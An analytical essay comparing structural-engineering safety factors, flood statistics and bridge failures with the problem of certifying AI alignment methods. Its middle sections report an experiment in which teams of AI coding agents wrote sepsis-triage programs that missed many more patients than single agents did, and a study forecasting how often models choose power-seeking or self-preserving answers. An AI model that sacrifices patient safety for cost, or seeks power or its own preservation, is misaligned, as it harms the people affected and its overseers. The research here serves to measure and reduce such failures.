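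Kosoy has the stronger argument about bridges, because anyone who writes down the equation can find the factor of 50 by setting r to 1. AI researchers have no comparable equation for how a trained network will behave in new situations. Kosoy sketched how such mathematics might guarantee safety. If a theorem showed that a certain kind of network can accurately learn any function in some class, and if a person's thinking for a day were a safe function in that class, then a network trained to imitate that person would be provably safe. Shah expected to find such an assumption implausible, but said he would change his mind substantially if he saw a mathematical definition that really captured safety.

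Kosoy also explained that when an assumption is only roughly true, theory lets engineers calculate how much an error in it would change the result, and then check that the likely error is within the margin. If the bridge's damping is really 0.5% instead of 1%, a force at the natural frequency produces 100 times the steady deflection instead of 50. Doubling the strength would cover this error if the designer had already allowed for resonance, but it would not be enough if the designer had left out frequency altogether.

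## Whether the load on an alignment method can be defined and given a frequency

Shah and Kosoy could argue about a force of size K because there is a standard way to measure force. An engineer can weigh a truck before it crosses a bridge and look up how often to expect a wind above a given strength. There is no agreed way to measure the load on an alignment method. The sample certificate described the load by the length of the tasks the system can do, the number of actions it takes and the attackers it meets, but it isn't obvious that any of these behaves like a load on a beam.

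### Length of task

The best-developed candidate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

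Horizons have grown very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

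The sample certificate covers systems with a horizon of up to 16 hours and includes tests at 32 hours, so it would not cover the newest models. An owner who kept switching to the latest model would use up a twofold margin in less than four months.

The human hour is also a less consistent unit than the pound. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A load factor of 1.6 on a beam raises the stress from the load by 60%, whether the load is light or heavy. A factor of 1.6 on a time horizon would add very little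 difficulty in one part of the scale and much more in another.

The measurements are rough as well. Cotra's 12-hour figure had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and often had to guess how long a person would need. METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler calculated that the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were faster or slower than typical skilled people by about as much as such people differ from one another. A system rated at 16 hours could then have a true horizon of 7 or 37 hours. The doubling time barely changed, since this kind of error shifts every model's horizon together. A regulator could therefore trust the trend more than the rating of any one system,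 but would need that rating to certify the system.

The rating also depends on the kind of work. METR's original tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a different index into METR's hours. But METR itself found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains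 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would show only what a system can do, while an alignment method fails when the system does something it shouldn't. Capability is still a plausible load, because a system that plans better can find better ways to fool the person who rewards it. But two systems with the same time horizon could place very different demands on a method if one had been trained much harder to maximize a score.

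### Actions, search, attackers and authority

The number of actions is easier to count, but it measures exposure rather than load, like the number of years a building stands. Ten million routine file edits may strain an alignment method less than one negotiation with a dishonest supplier. METR separates the number of tasks from their length, treating a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split the work.

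Strength of optimization means how hard a system searches for the best-scoring result. One measure is the number of options it chooses from. Suppose one plan in 10,000 gets an unbeatable score by exploiting a mistake in the scoring. If a system picks the best of 10 random plans, the chance that they include such a plan is 0.1%. With 1,000 plans the chance is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is practically certain. Strength of optimization is the candidate that behaves most like a physical load, because increasing it reliably exposes more flaws. But developers can count only the options they have the system write out. A trained network may also compare options internally, and nobody knows how to count those.

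Testers can measure an attacker's effort in hours, dollars or attempts, but the effort an attack takes can change. A trick that takes an expert three weeks to find may take everyone else a minute to use once the expert publishes it. Unlike the wind, an attacker also looks for the weakest point.

The owner of an AI agent decides how much authority it has, such as which files it can change and how much money it can spend, and can check those limits at any time. No other candidate for the load is as easy to control. However, authority mostly determines how much damage a failure would do, which makes it more like a building's risk category than a load. People also can't always tell which of two agents has more authority. An agent that can read email and make payments has more than one that can only read email, but nobody can say in general whether authority over payments is greater than authority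 over medical records.

### What makes one load on a beam worse than another

Ranking loads is harder than it looks, even for a beam. Suppose a 20-foot beam supported at each end could carry either 20,000 pounds of stored paper spread evenly along it or one 10,000-pound machine at the middle.

Engineers compare the two by the bending moment each causes, the turning effect that bends the beam. For an even load of w pounds per foot on a span of L feet, the largest moment is wL²/8. For a single weight P at the middle, it is PL/4. Engineers also need the shear force, which tends to slide one slice of the beam past the next.

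| Load | Total weight (lb) | Largest bending moment (foot-pounds) | Largest shear force (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, spread evenly | 20,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Machine, at the middle | 10,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

The machine weighs half as much as the paper but bends the beam just as hard, so the load should be measured by bending moment rather than total weight. The stress from bending is proportional to the moment. If the beam can carry a moment of 50,000 foot-pounds, it can carry 30,000 in the same direction, whatever mix of people and furniture causes it. One calculation therefore covers all such arrangements, and nobody has to list them.

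The ranking holds only within one mode of failure. In shear the paper is twice as severe as the machine, which is why designers check each limit state separately. Where a beam runs over several supports, clearing the furniture from one span can increase the bending in the next, so designers check partly loaded floors as well as full ones. They can find the worst arrangement because they can calculate the bending moment for any arrangement.

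To certify an alignment method this way, a regulator would need a quantity that predicts a particular kind of failure, and a reason to believe that a method that passes at a high value also passes at every lower one. Nobody has either. In METR's data, task length is only a loose guide to difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. An agent can therefore consistently finish a three-hour task but fail a 90-minute one. Those are failures of ability, but there is no obvious reason for good behavior to follow task length more closely.

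The ranking also fails for methods that use one AI to check another, because these methods depend on how capable the checker is relative to the AI it checks. If the owner replaces a strong checker with a weak one, the system as a whole becomes less capable and less safe.

### Teams of agents

Building codes list the combinations of loads that a designer must check, because a roof that can carry the heaviest snow and the strongest wind separately may not survive them together. Similarly, an AI company can test an agent on its own and then use nine copies of it as a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good behavior carries over from a single agent to a team, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

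In one task, the AI had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It could study 400 patient records, and the researchers scored the program on 100 others, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the AI had to decide which goal to give up. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, and even if the program discharged the other 73, the average would be $1,445.

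In the team, a manager agent split the work into eight parts, and eight coder agents each wrote one. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 patients with sepsis than a single agent's did, a difference of 59 percentage points. In a second task, the AI had to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, and again it could not fully achieve both goals.

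| Model | Team's safety shortfall, sepsis task (percentage points) | Team's safety shortfall, news task (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

The two columns measure different things, so a point in one is not equivalent to a point in the other. But the order of the models can still be compared, and Mythos Preview had the largest shortfall on one task and the smallest on the other. A ranking of the models' teamwork based on the sepsis results would therefore have misplaced Mythos Preview for the news task.

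To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it when they did. In a statistical analysis across all five models, those three behaviors accounted for 84% of the difference on the sepsis task. They explained much less on the news task, where they mattered consistently for only one model. Each coder had roughly followed its instructions to write its own part, and nobody was responsible for the whole program. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility.

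Group chats and peer review among the agents did not reliably help. It worked better to make one coder responsible for safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Together, these two changes brought most of the teams back to about the level of a single agent, though Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the news task.

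Teams of agents may usually behave better than the 59 points suggest, because the experiment forces a conflict between safety and cost, and a team that chose to save money was still pursuing one of its stated goals. Even so, the result shows that tests of a single agent can't justify certifying a team. Structural engineers can predict the combined effect of snow and furniture on an ordinary beam because the bending moments add. AI researchers have no such rule for predicting the combined effect of teamwork and a long task.

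### How hydrologists estimate rare floods

Even if someone found a good unit, a regulator would still need to know how often the load reaches a given size. Hydrologists face the same problem when a town wants protection from a 500-year flood but has only 50 years of records.

They usually start with the largest flow in each year, which gives 50 numbers, and fit a curve to them. Extreme-value theory helps with the choice of curve. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent quantities tends toward one of three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of the quantities themselves. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the flood with a return period of T years is

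a − b × ln(−ln(1 − 1/T)),

where the hydrologist calculates a and b from the record. For long return periods this is almost the same as a + b × ln T, so every tenfold increase in T adds about the same amount.

If a river's yearly maximum averages 1,000 cubic meters per second with a standard deviation of 300, then a is 865 and b is 234. The 10-year flood is about 1,390 cubic meters per second, the 100-year flood 1,940 and the 1,000-year flood 2,480. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for T, these lie close to a straight line, which the hydrologist extends beyond the record. If the river's floods follow the type with a heavier tail, which a short record may not reveal, the line should curve upward and the 1,000-year flood will be larger.

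The calculation also assumes that the river doesn't change. Suppose that paving, deforestation or a wetter climate makes every flood 20% larger. A flow of 1,940 then has a chance of about 3.9% each year instead of 1%, so the 100-year flood has become a 25-year flood, although the old record doesn't show it.

Milly and colleagues argued in *Stationarity Is Dead*, a 2008 article in *Science*, that water planners should stop assuming by default that rivers vary within fixed limits. Under Bulletin 17C, the US government's guidelines on flood frequency, analysts still assume that flood risk stays constant over time, but they may use a changing distribution when they have enough evidence to quantify the change. This caution is understandable, because a trend fitted to a short record can be wrong.

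AI changes too fast even for that compromise. The 96 experts who wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio (2025), finished assessing the capabilities and risks of advanced AI on December 5, 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a note warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the experts finished. A return period based on last year's AI incidents would mostly describe models that people had stopped using.

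### Three million trials

A developer that can't wait for a record can make one by testing. As with return periods, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of failure on each. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the developer needs enough clean trials that a system failing at rate p would have had only a 5% chance of passing them all:

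(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p.

To support a claimed failure rate of one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million in total.

The sample certificate required a failure rate of no more than 1 in a billion per action, or 1 in 3 billion with its margin. Testing the stricter rate directly would take 9 billion trials without a failure, which is 900 times the number of actions the agent would take during the life of the certificate.

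Someone also has to judge each result. If a person spent one minute on each of three million trials, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. METR doesn't publish a time horizon even for a 99% success rate (two nines), partly because it would need many more tasks than it has. A few broken tasks could also distort the estimate.

Most test results are not independent either. A developer might write 3,000 situations and run each one 1,000 times. If repeated runs of the same situation have a correlation of 0.1, the three million runs provide about as much information as 30,000 independent ones, and they can support a claimed failure rate no lower than about 1 in 10,000. Nguyen and Fithian added a correlation of this kind to their model of METR's data. GPT-5 always passes some tasks and always fails others, which suggests that the correlation can be large. Developers can address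 this by testing more situations, but these are harder to produce than more runs.

### Forecasting failures from smaller tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely a model is to give a harmful answer, which is called the elicitation probability. This provides more information per test than recording only whether the model gave one. A model may refuse a request almost every time and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it. Researchers can calculate the chance of a specific harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text, without repeating the request a million times.

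Their method closely resembles the hydrologist's. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They then fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of their rarity, and extend the line to much larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the most dangerous query in a typical 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. Written as powers of ten, the chances are 10^−8 and 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and if the scores lie on a straight line, it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase:

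| Number of queries | Forecast chance of a harmful answer to the most dangerous query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000, and also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000. Their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000.

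The average error was much worse, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the misses must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Regulators should worry most about underestimates of the danger, and the simpler method underestimated it 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the better method.

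The forecasts did better in a more realistic test, where the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for key information anywhere in the text. The average error was a factor of about 1.5. They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and forecast how many would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the simpler method. A model's choice on a multiple-choice question may differ from what it would do as an agent.

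A hydrologist who estimates a 500-year flood from 50 years of data extends the record tenfold. The largest forecasts here extended their data several thousandfold, and the researchers hope the same line holds for the billions of queries that popular models receive each day. Nobody has checked whether it holds over the millionfold extension from 1,000 queries to a billion.

The paper does not study distribution shift, though it notes that attackers adapt and that people put models to new uses. The method therefore only partly answers the question about return periods. It can estimate how often a known kind of load will cause a failure if the supply of queries doesn't change, but it can't give the frequency of a kind of load that was missing from the test.

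### What failure rate to tolerate

Even if developers could measure a failure rate, someone would still have to decide how low it must be. Cars and aircraft have standards that set how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no such standards, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

The proposals so far mostly give the form of a limit but not the numbers. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer might claim that the chance of a cyberattack causing more than X billion dollars in damage or Y deaths is no more than Z%. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give a similar template in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), in which an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. They think limits on risk are better founded than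 limits on capability but much harder to check. They therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to help choose capability limits, and then rely mainly on the capability limits when making decisions. A regulator would then still face the problem of measuring capability.

American structural engineers aim for a failure chance of about 3 in 100,000 per year for an ordinary building, and about 1 in 15 million for a hospital whose failure would be sudden and widespread. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimates the risk of human extinction at above 10% within a decade. If that risk were spread evenly over the decade, each person alive would face a more than 1% chance of dying from it each year. That is at least about a thousand times the 1 in 100,000 that Dutch engineers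 accept for people in existing buildings.

However, a committee chose the structural targets as limits on how much risk a design may carry, after calibrating them against buildings that people already trusted. Hubinger's 10% is an uncalibrated guess at how much risk there is across everything that developers might build in ten years. The newsletter adds that Hubinger considers current models low-risk. Someone who thinks the 10% estimate is far too high could still want the same limit on risk as Hubinger.

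The Dutch figure could be a starting point for a limit on extinction risk, since it would be odd to let AI put everyone at more risk than a building may put its occupants. The limit should probably be much lower, because building codes demand more where one failure would kill many people. But even 1 in 100,000 per year would be impossible to confirm from experience, since by the same arithmetic as before it would take 300,000 years without a failure. Engineers don't have to wait that long, because a country with a million buildings gains a million building-years of experience every year. For a failure that would affect the whole world, each year adds only one year of experience.

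## Structures that failed under loads their designers had not planned for

A design load protects people only if the designers plan for the right load. They may overlook the kind of load the structure will meet, or underestimate its size. The load may also grow after the structure opens. Even when designers predict the load correctly, they may misjudge how the structure will respond to it. Each of the four failures below shows one of these mistakes. A larger factor of safety would have helped in some cases, but in others it would have made little difference or even done harm.

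### Tacoma Narrows: the wrong kind of load

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and fell four months later. Its engineers treated wind as a steady sideways push, and the bridge could resist a much harder push than it ever met. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by the Washington State Department of Transportation (WSDOT), reports that the design fully met the requirements of accepted theory. The wind was only about 40 miles per hour on the day the bridge fell, according to The Engineer's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*. An ordinary office in New York must now withstand a gust of 117 miles per hour, which pushes more than eight times as hard.

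The bridge was unusually slender. Its center span was 2,800 feet long, but its deck was only about 39 feet wide and its stiffening girders only 8 feet deep. The girders were also solid, so they forced wind above and below the deck, while the open trusses on other suspension bridges let it through. People nicknamed the bridge Galloping Gertie because its deck rose and fell in the wind, but engineers did not think the motion threatened the structure.

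Shortly after 10 a.m. on November 7, a band at the middle of the north cable slipped, and the deck began to twist instead of rising and falling. About an hour later the center span fell. Structure magazine (2022) reports that the towers then tilted 12 feet toward the shore because the center span's weight no longer balanced the side spans.

Vortices, or swirls of air, peeled off the edge of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge's deck about four times too often to drive its twisting by resonance. They were the wind's only obvious rhythm, yet F. B. Farquharson, a professor who tested models of the bridge in a wind tunnel, blamed resonance, as many textbooks still do. On a deck of this shape, the number of vortices per second is roughly 0.11 times the wind speed divided by the deck's depth. At 40 mph, or 59 feet per second, an 8-foot girder sheds about 0.8 vortices per second, while the bridge was twisting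 about once every five seconds.

Most engineers now favor another explanation, called torsional flutter, in which the twisting itself produces the force that keeps it going. A tilted deck meets the wind at an angle, as a wing does, and the air tilts it further. The steel then springs back, and the deck swings past level and tilts the other way. If the push from the air lags behind the tilt by the right amount, it acts in the direction the deck is already moving and adds energy in every cycle. This force would have disappeared if the deck had stopped moving, whereas a force that causes resonance keeps its rhythm whether or not the bridge moves. Vortices may have helped start the motion, and WSDOT notes that experts still disagree about the details.

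Below a critical wind speed, the bridge's damping removes more energy than the wind adds, and the twisting dies away. Above that speed it grows. Each swing is about

e^(−2πζ)

times as large as the one a cycle earlier, where ζ is the net damping, meaning the structure's own damping minus the part that the wind cancels. Suppose the structure has 1% damping. In still air, each swing is 94% as large as the last. If the wind cancels 3%, the net damping is −2%, each swing is 13% larger than the last, and the motion doubles every five or six cycles. Resonance with 1% damping levels off at 50 times the steady deflection, whereas this formula sets no upper limit on flutter.

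Doubling the bridge's strength without making it stiffer would have achieved little, because at five seconds per cycle the twisting would have reached the new breaking point only about half a minute later. The formula doesn't hold at large angles, and the real bridge twisted for an hour before it fell. But by then the road was tilting by as much as 45 degrees, which no ordinary factor of safety on a steady wind would cover.

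A stiffer deck would have helped, because stiffness raises the wind speed at which flutter starts. An earlier design by the engineer Clark Eldridge had a truss 25 feet deep, and WSDOT quotes a senior engineer who has no doubt that it would have been stable in the wind that destroyed the bridge. The deeper truss would have provided a margin of a sort, but Leon Moisseiff, who designed the bridge that was built, had no reason to spend money on it, because in the theory of the time wind hardly affected a deck's vertical motion.

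The federal government appointed the engineers Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff to investigate, and they delivered their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, in March 1941. According to WSDOT, they mainly blamed the bridge's excessive flexibility and said engineers understood little about aerodynamic forces and needed to test models in wind tunnels.

Wind had already wrecked light, flexible suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling had designed the Brooklyn Bridge to be stable in it. By the 1930s, the leading designers blamed the old collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Four months after the Tacoma failure, J. K. Finch of Columbia University published a history of these accidents and concluded that engineers had forgotten them. Rohin Shah has worried about designers who leave out the rhythm of the wind because they have never seen it bring down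 a bridge. Earlier engineers had seen wind do this, but the Tacoma design did not reflect what they knew.

### Fukushima Daiichi: an underestimated load

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had planned for tsunamis, but much smaller ones than the one that hit Japan's east coast on March 11, 2011. The flood disabled the plant's emergency power and cooling, and three reactors melted down. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, traces how TEPCO's estimates of tsunami height changed.

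| Year | Highest water level (m) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 | Level recorded at a port 50 km away during the 1960 tsunami from Chile |
| 2002 | 5.7 | 145 simulations by a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers |
| 2008, trial only | 15.7 | The same method, with a large earthquake directly off Fukushima |
| 2008–2009, trial only | 9.2 | The same method, with a model of an earthquake in the year 869 |
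| 2009 | 6.1 | The 2002 method, with newer data on the seabed and tides |
| 2011, actual | 13.1 at the shore, 15.5 on the site | |

The 1966 figure was still the licensed design basis on the day of the accident. TEPCO made the later estimates voluntarily. It raised its seawater pumps in response to the official estimates but never formally submitted the results to the regulator.

The estimates depended mainly on where TEPCO assumed an earthquake could start. The engineering society's method used historical earthquakes, and the records showed no large one in the part of the offshore trench facing Fukushima. According to TEPCO, a government research body warned in 2002 that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench. TEPCO tested this assumption in 2008 by moving a model of an 1896 earthquake from farther north to the area off Fukushima. The highest estimate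 rose to 15.7 meters, slightly above the flood three years later.

A short record with no earthquake is weak evidence that a site will never have one. If an earthquake has a return period of 1,000 years, the chance that a 400-year record contains none is 0.999^400, or 67%.

TEPCO did not adopt the higher figure. The electric utilities asked the engineering society to review the assumption, and in August 2010 TEPCO set up a group to study protective measures, but it took no precautions in the meantime. According to the IAEA, this was partly because no large earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima, the method was the accepted national standard, and other official bodies had also left out such an earthquake. A trial calculation in 2006 had also estimated the chance of a wave above 10 meters at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year, although TEPCO did not treat this as a real frequency.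 The Carnegie Endowment (2012) argues that TEPCO and the regulator gave too little attention to evidence that large tsunamis had flooded the surrounding region about once every thousand years.

A larger factor of safety could have saved the plant, but it would have had to be about five. TEPCO had built the first four reactors on ground 10 meters above the reference level, which was already 3.2 times the height of the design tsunami, but the flood reached 15.5 meters. The earthquake also lowered the site by about 0.66 meters shortly before the water arrived.

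The owner of the Onagawa plant, 120 km north of Fukushima, took a tsunami of 2 to 3 meters as the design basis in 1970 but built the plant on ground at 14.8 meters. The 2011 wave reached 13.8 meters there, and the reactors shut down safely. Another meter of water might have changed that, because floods have what the IAEA calls a cliff-edge effect. Water slightly above floor level can ruin a whole room of electrical equipment, whereas a slightly overloaded steel beam usually bends. The earthquake's shaking also exceeded some of Fukushima's design values, but the IAEA found that conservative design had prevented serious consequences from the shaking.

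People still disagree about whether TEPCO should have foreseen the wave. NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's investigation commission, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* reports that in June 2025 the Tokyo High Court found it was not foreseeable and overturned an order for former executives to pay 13 trillion yen. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) describes a September ruling that ordered TEPCO to pay damages to some evacuees but did not hold the government responsible. Following Japan's Supreme Court, the Osaka judges saw a substantial possibility that the accident would have happened anyway.

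TEPCO's figures lend some support to that doubt. The 2008 trial gave 15.7 meters at the southern end of the site but only 9.3 meters directly in front of the first four reactors, which is below ground level there. A sea wall built strictly to those figures might have left the front of the plant open. But the trial was good evidence that the official estimate of about 6 meters was far too low, and a cautious owner could have protected the generators and pumps without knowing exactly where the water would come from.

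### The Francis Scott Key Bridge: a load that grew

The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore opened in 1977. Its designers followed a 1969 highway standard that did not mention ship strikes, but they still protected the two main piers with fenders of timber and crushable concrete and placed four dolphins (large concrete-filled steel cylinders) in the water nearby. In 1980 the container ship Blue Nagoya lost its steering and hit Pier 17. The fender stopped the ship but was destroyed, and the pier suffered only minor damage. The bridge's owner rebuilt the fender to the original specification.

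On March 26, 2024, the container ship Dali lost power and hit the same pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge that the Blue Nagoya had hit. The Dali was 984 feet long, compared with the Blue Nagoya's 390 feet, and weighed about ten times as much. The bridge collapsed and six road workers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the first loss of power to a wire whose label had kept it from going all the way into its connector. According to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the pier could resist a sideways force of about 5.5 million pounds, and the ship hit it with more than four times that force.

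Engineers already had a way to calculate this risk. In 1980 a ship had brought down the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida and killed 35 people. The accident eventually led the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) to publish a method in 1991. For each pier and type of ship, the engineer multiplies five numbers:

yearly frequency of collapse = ships per year × chance that a ship goes off course × chance that it then hits the pier × chance that the hit brings down the bridge × a reduction for anything that shields the pier.

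The bridge's total annual risk of collapse is the sum of the results. After the Key Bridge collapsed, the NTSB calculated this total in *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) as 0.002921, or one collapse in about 340 years. AASHTO's limit for a critical bridge is 0.0001, or one in 10,000 years, so the risk was about 29 times the limit. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance of collapse over 50 years would be 14%, compared with 0.5% at the limit.

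Each time an ocean-going ship passed between the main piers, it had only about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of bringing down the bridge, but such ships made that passage 3,775 times in 2023.

Nobody had done this calculation while the bridge was standing. AASHTO recommended it for older bridges, but federal highway officials could not require it, although they could order an owner to check how much traffic an existing bridge could carry. Inspectors rated the bridge's condition as satisfactory in 2021 and 2023, but they were looking for signs that it had weakened and did not assess the danger from passing ships. The weight of container cargo through Baltimore grew 61% between 2013 and 2023, and a wider Panama Canal had been letting larger ships through since 2016. A local harbor committee that included the bridge's owner discussed the risks of larger ships for several years without acting.

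A larger safety factor on road traffic would not have saved Baltimore's Key Bridge from the container ship Dali in 2024, because trucks push a bridge down and ships push it sideways. A factor on ship impact could have helped if the design had included that load and the factor had been large enough. In AASHTO's formula, the force of an impact grows with the ship's speed and with the square root of the weight it can carry. The Dali was about ten times as large as the Blue Nagoya, which hit the bridge in 1980, so it would hit about 3.2 times as hard at the same speed. A pier designed to survive the Blue Nagoya with a factor of 2 would therefore have failed under the Dali. A factor of 3.2 would have been just enough, but a larger ship could still have exceeded it.

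AASHTO instead tells designers to allow for growth in the number and size of ships over a bridge's life, and advises owners to assess bridges that predate its guidance. In March 2025 the NTSB listed 68 older bridges whose owners did not know the risk of collapse from a ship collision. By November, 13 owners had finished the calculation, and five of them had found at least one bridge above the limit. Owners of such bridges can keep ships away from the piers instead of rebuilding them. At the Delaware Memorial Bridge, eight protective barriers called dolphins, each 80 feet across, cost $90 to $100 million. Replacing the Key Bridge will cost an estimated $4.3 to $5.2 billion.

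*Maryland Transportation Authority's Statement on National Transportation Safety Board Final Report* (2025), issued by the bridge's owner, attributes the collapse solely to the Dali and its owners' negligence, and adds that the bridge complied with its federal permits. The bridge did comply, and the loose wire explains why the ship hit it. But the NTSB points out that ships hit bridges for many reasons, including bad weather and pilot error, and that most past strikes did not involve a loss of power or steering. A bridge owner can't prevent all of these strikes, but can find out what one would do to the bridge. The expiry terms in the sample certificate are meant to prevent the same problem by ending the approval when the AI system changes.

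### Northridge: a mistaken belief about strength

The magnitude 6.7 Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on January 17, 1994. Engineers had considered buildings with welded steel frames among the safest in an earthquake. In these frames, welds join the beams rigidly to the columns, and the frame resists sideways motion by bending.

The designers expected a rare earthquake to damage the frames. An office building that could survive one without any permanent bending would be very expensive, so designers rely on ductility, the ability of steel to stretch and bend a long way before it breaks. The ends of the beams are meant to yield and absorb the earthquake's energy, much as a paper clip can bend back and forth several times before it snaps. Engineers believed that a standard joint could bend about 0.02 radians, or just over one degree, beyond the point of permanent deformation without losing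 strength. In a story 13 feet high, that allows one floor to shift about 3 inches relative to the next.

After the earthquake, inspectors found cracked joints in more than 100 buildings. The buildings ranged from one story to 26, and some were decades old while others were still under construction. Some were in areas where the shaking had been only moderate. The cracks often started at the weld between the column and the beam's bottom flange, the wide plate along its lower edge, and many joints cracked after little or no bending. None of these buildings collapsed. Many looked almost unharmed, and inspectors had to strip away finishes and fireproofing to find the damage.

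The Federal Emergency Management Agency funded a research program, completed in 2000, in which engineers found that several causes had combined. The usual weld metal was brittle. Welders left a steel strip under the weld, which created a notch where a crack could start. The beam's web, the vertical plate in its middle, got in the way of welding and inspecting the bottom flange. Builders had also begun using larger beams than those in the laboratory tests that had established the joint's reputation.

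The welds also broke because the beams were too strong. A designer expects a beam to yield before it can pull hard enough to break its weld, but mills often delivered steel that yielded well above its specified strength. American earthquake rules now assume that beams of one common grade, specified at 36,000 pounds per square inch, yield at 1.5 times that, or 54,000. At that stress, a flange with a cross-section of 10 square inches pulls on its weld with 540,000 pounds instead of 360,000.

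A larger factor of safety on the beams could have made the joints worse, because a bigger beam pulls harder on them before it yields. One solution engineers adopted was to cut away part of the beam's flanges a short distance from the column, so that the beam bends at the narrow section and the weld never receives the full force. They also required tougher weld metal and tests of full-size joints.

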